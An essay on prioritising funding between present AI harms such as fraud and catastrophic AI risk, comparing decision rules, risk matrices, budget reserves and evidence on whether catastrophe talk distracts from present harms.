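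Touzet and colleagues argue that developers should have to prove that the probability of the most severe AI harms is zero. The US Navy certifies submarines in a similar way. Engineers must produce verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight, and an estimated probability does not count. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet provide such proof for advanced AI, because developers train these systems instead of assembling them from parts they understand.

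A regulator that sets a limit still has to find a way to meet it. If p were 2 percent and each $10 million removed 1 percent of the remaining probability, lowering p to 0.2 percent would cost about $2.3 billion. A regulator without that money would have to stop the activity or let it continue above the limit. If the estimated range for p includes the limit, the regulator must also decide whether developers have to prove that they are below it.

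Worst-case regret compares each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight. A funder who chooses A misses out on $50 million if p turns out to be 2 percent, and one who chooses B misses out on $45 million if p is 0.1 percent, so B is slightly better. Splitting the money is better still, because a funder who puts 53 percent into B and 47 percent into A can miss out on at most about $24 million, assuming that half the money buys half the effect.

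This rule suits people who accept the range but do not trust any average over it. Its weakness is that only the ends of the range affect the result. Raising the top from 2 to 3 percent would increase B's share to 69 percent, so a pessimist could shift money to B by widening the range.

| Rule | Choice if p = 0.1% | If p = 0.5% | If p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | A | A | B |
| Value at risk, 95% | A | A | A |
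| Average of the worst 1% of years | B | B | A |
| Limit of 0.2% a year | A | B | B |
| Worst-case regret, no splitting | B | B | B |

Expected loss is the best starting point for small programmes because it directly measures how much harm the money prevents. A limit can still override it for harms that society refuses to accept, and worst-case regret can help divide the money when nobody can narrow the range of estimates.

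### Why a risk matrix can misrank

Many organisations rank risks using a matrix, a grid with frequency on one side, severity on the other and a colour in each cell. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend matrices to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Matrices are easy to use and explain, and a company can place catastrophes on the same grid as financial risks.

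*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 percent. Such a matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 is high. A risk that is high on both scales is red, one that is low on both is green, and the rest are yellow.

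| | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, mild harm | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Yellow |
| Rarer, more serious harm | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Green |

The second harm is twice as large as the first but has the lower rating. Such errors are most likely when common harms are mild and rare ones are severe, as with AI fraud and AI-assisted pandemics. If frequency always equalled 0.75 minus severity, every yellow risk on this grid would be smaller than every green one, and ranking the risks at random would be better than using the grid.

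Recolouring the cells of a risk matrix cannot fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks of equal size lie along curves, while the cells are rectangles. Under Cox's rules for a consistent matrix, a three-by-three grid with three colours has only one possible colouring. In that colouring, the whole lowest-frequency row is green, so a catastrophe in that row counts as low risk however many people it would kill.

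The errors may be less common in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. Every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than those rated low, although risks within the low category covered a thousandfold range. The matrix misranked risks only when the researchers added artificial data points. They advise using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

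How finely an analyst divides harms can also change a rating. If Harm B were split into ten equally likely variants, each would have a tenth of its probability and might be rated green. Where nobody can estimate likelihood, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, judged mainly by how well existing safeguards would work. That helps a company find weak defences. But neither kind of matrix shows the cost of reducing a risk, which decided the order of A and B.

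### Minimum shares and reviews

A funder with $100 million could reserve $30 million for each list and let all programmes compete for the other $40 million. The reserved money limits the damage if either set of estimates is seriously wrong, and it keeps experienced staff working on both kinds of harm.

This insurance can reduce total savings. Suppose savings stay in proportion to spending. If p is 0.1 percent, the $30 million reserved for B saves $15 million but could have saved $150 million if spent on A. If p is 2 percent, the $30 million reserved for A saves $150 million but could have saved $300 million if spent on B. The funder should therefore reduce the reserved shares as the range for p narrows. No formula gives the right shares, but the funder could reasonably start with a split that minimises worst-case regret.

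Reviews should happen on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and whenever new evidence could reverse the order. For Harm B, that evidence might be a test in which an AI model completes a step experts thought it could not. For Harm A, it might be a finding that the programme cuts fraud by 2 percent instead of 5. The programme's saving would then fall to $20 million, and B would match it at a probability of only 0.4 percent.

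Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them, and how confident the analysts are. When a new incident report or usage log arrives, the analysts can see which assumptions to recheck. Koessler and Schuett say companies should assess risks both before training a new model and before releasing it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Critics of expected loss point out that someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $500 trillion has an expected cost of $500 million a year. If the imagined loss were a thousand times larger, its expected cost would exceed that of every other item on the list.

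*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that when analysts are unsure of a risk's basic structure, their estimates keep a heavy tail even after they learn from data. The average may then depend mostly on extreme outcomes about which they have almost no evidence, even if nobody is exaggerating.

Ranking programmes by the losses they prevent removes some of these cases. If a $10 million programme cut the one-in-a-million risk by 1 percent, it would prevent only $5 million in expected losses. Jones's model likewise implies spending nothing if the chance of extinction over the decade is below about 0.24 percent and the other baseline assumptions are unchanged, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

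That threshold counts only people alive today. A funder who gives enough weight to future generations could justify spending on a far smaller risk, so the ranking should show the results with and without future generations included. The evidence standard and the share of the budget reserved for recorded harms also keep funders from spending everything on an imagined loss.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

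Another objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. People who read the headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did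 not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The evidence for this drop was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and the drop did not appear again in a third experiment with 4,800 people.

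The experiments measured survey answers after brief exposure to headlines, not how officials spend money over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. It observes that companies still show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, but this evidence doesn't cover public budgets.

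When a budget is fixed, spending more on catastrophic risks leaves less for recorded harms such as fraud and discrimination. Researchers could measure how much less by comparing what agencies spent on those harms before and after they took on catastrophic risks. If a funder publishes the minimum share of its budget for recorded harms, outsiders can at least see when the funder lowers it.

### Who bears the loss

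Two programmes that each save $50 million can help very different people. One might spare 50,000 pensioners a loss of $1,000 each, while the other saves a bank the whole amount. A funder could give more weight to poorer people's losses. If the weight were inversely proportional to income, $1,000 lost by someone who earns $20,000 a year would count five times as much as the same loss to someone who earns $100,000.

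Placing a money value on lives causes a similar problem. Jones uses $10 million per life, a standard figure in US policy. If a funder used lower values for poorer countries, the same number of deaths would rank lower there. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* also criticizes wealthy people in the global North for worrying about existential risk "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

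The people most at risk from AI may have little power to reduce that risk. MIT's experts rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers and governments. Each entry on the list should therefore give deaths, injuries and the groups affected as well as the financial loss. Some harms, such as the loss of democratic rights, can't be convincingly expressed in money, and officials have to weigh them openly instead of counting them as zero.

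### Measures that serve both lists

Some measures reduce both kinds of harm. Suppose a third programme, C, also costs $10 million. It would cut fraud by 3 percent and the probability of Harm B by 0.6 percent of its value.

| Yearly probability of B | A saves | B saves | C saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $5 million | $33 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| 2% | $50 million | $100 million | $90 million |

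C is weaker than A against fraud and weaker than B against the catastrophe, but is the best choice when p is between about 0.67 and 1.5 percent. A funder who chose C would miss out on at most $17 million, a lower maximum than for A, B or a split between them.

Backup systems let a hospital keep working when its own software fails for a day or when an AI model fails at every hospital that uses it. Better security at an AI company can prevent ordinary data theft as well as the theft of a dangerous model. Detailed logs help investigators explain both small failures and near misses.

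Reducing present harm may make a catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity. It describes ways this could happen but does not estimate the size of the effect. A funder should therefore credit an anti-fraud programme with preventing catastrophe only if there is evidence that reducing fraud makes one less likely. Without that requirement, almost any programme against present harms could also count as catastrophe prevention.
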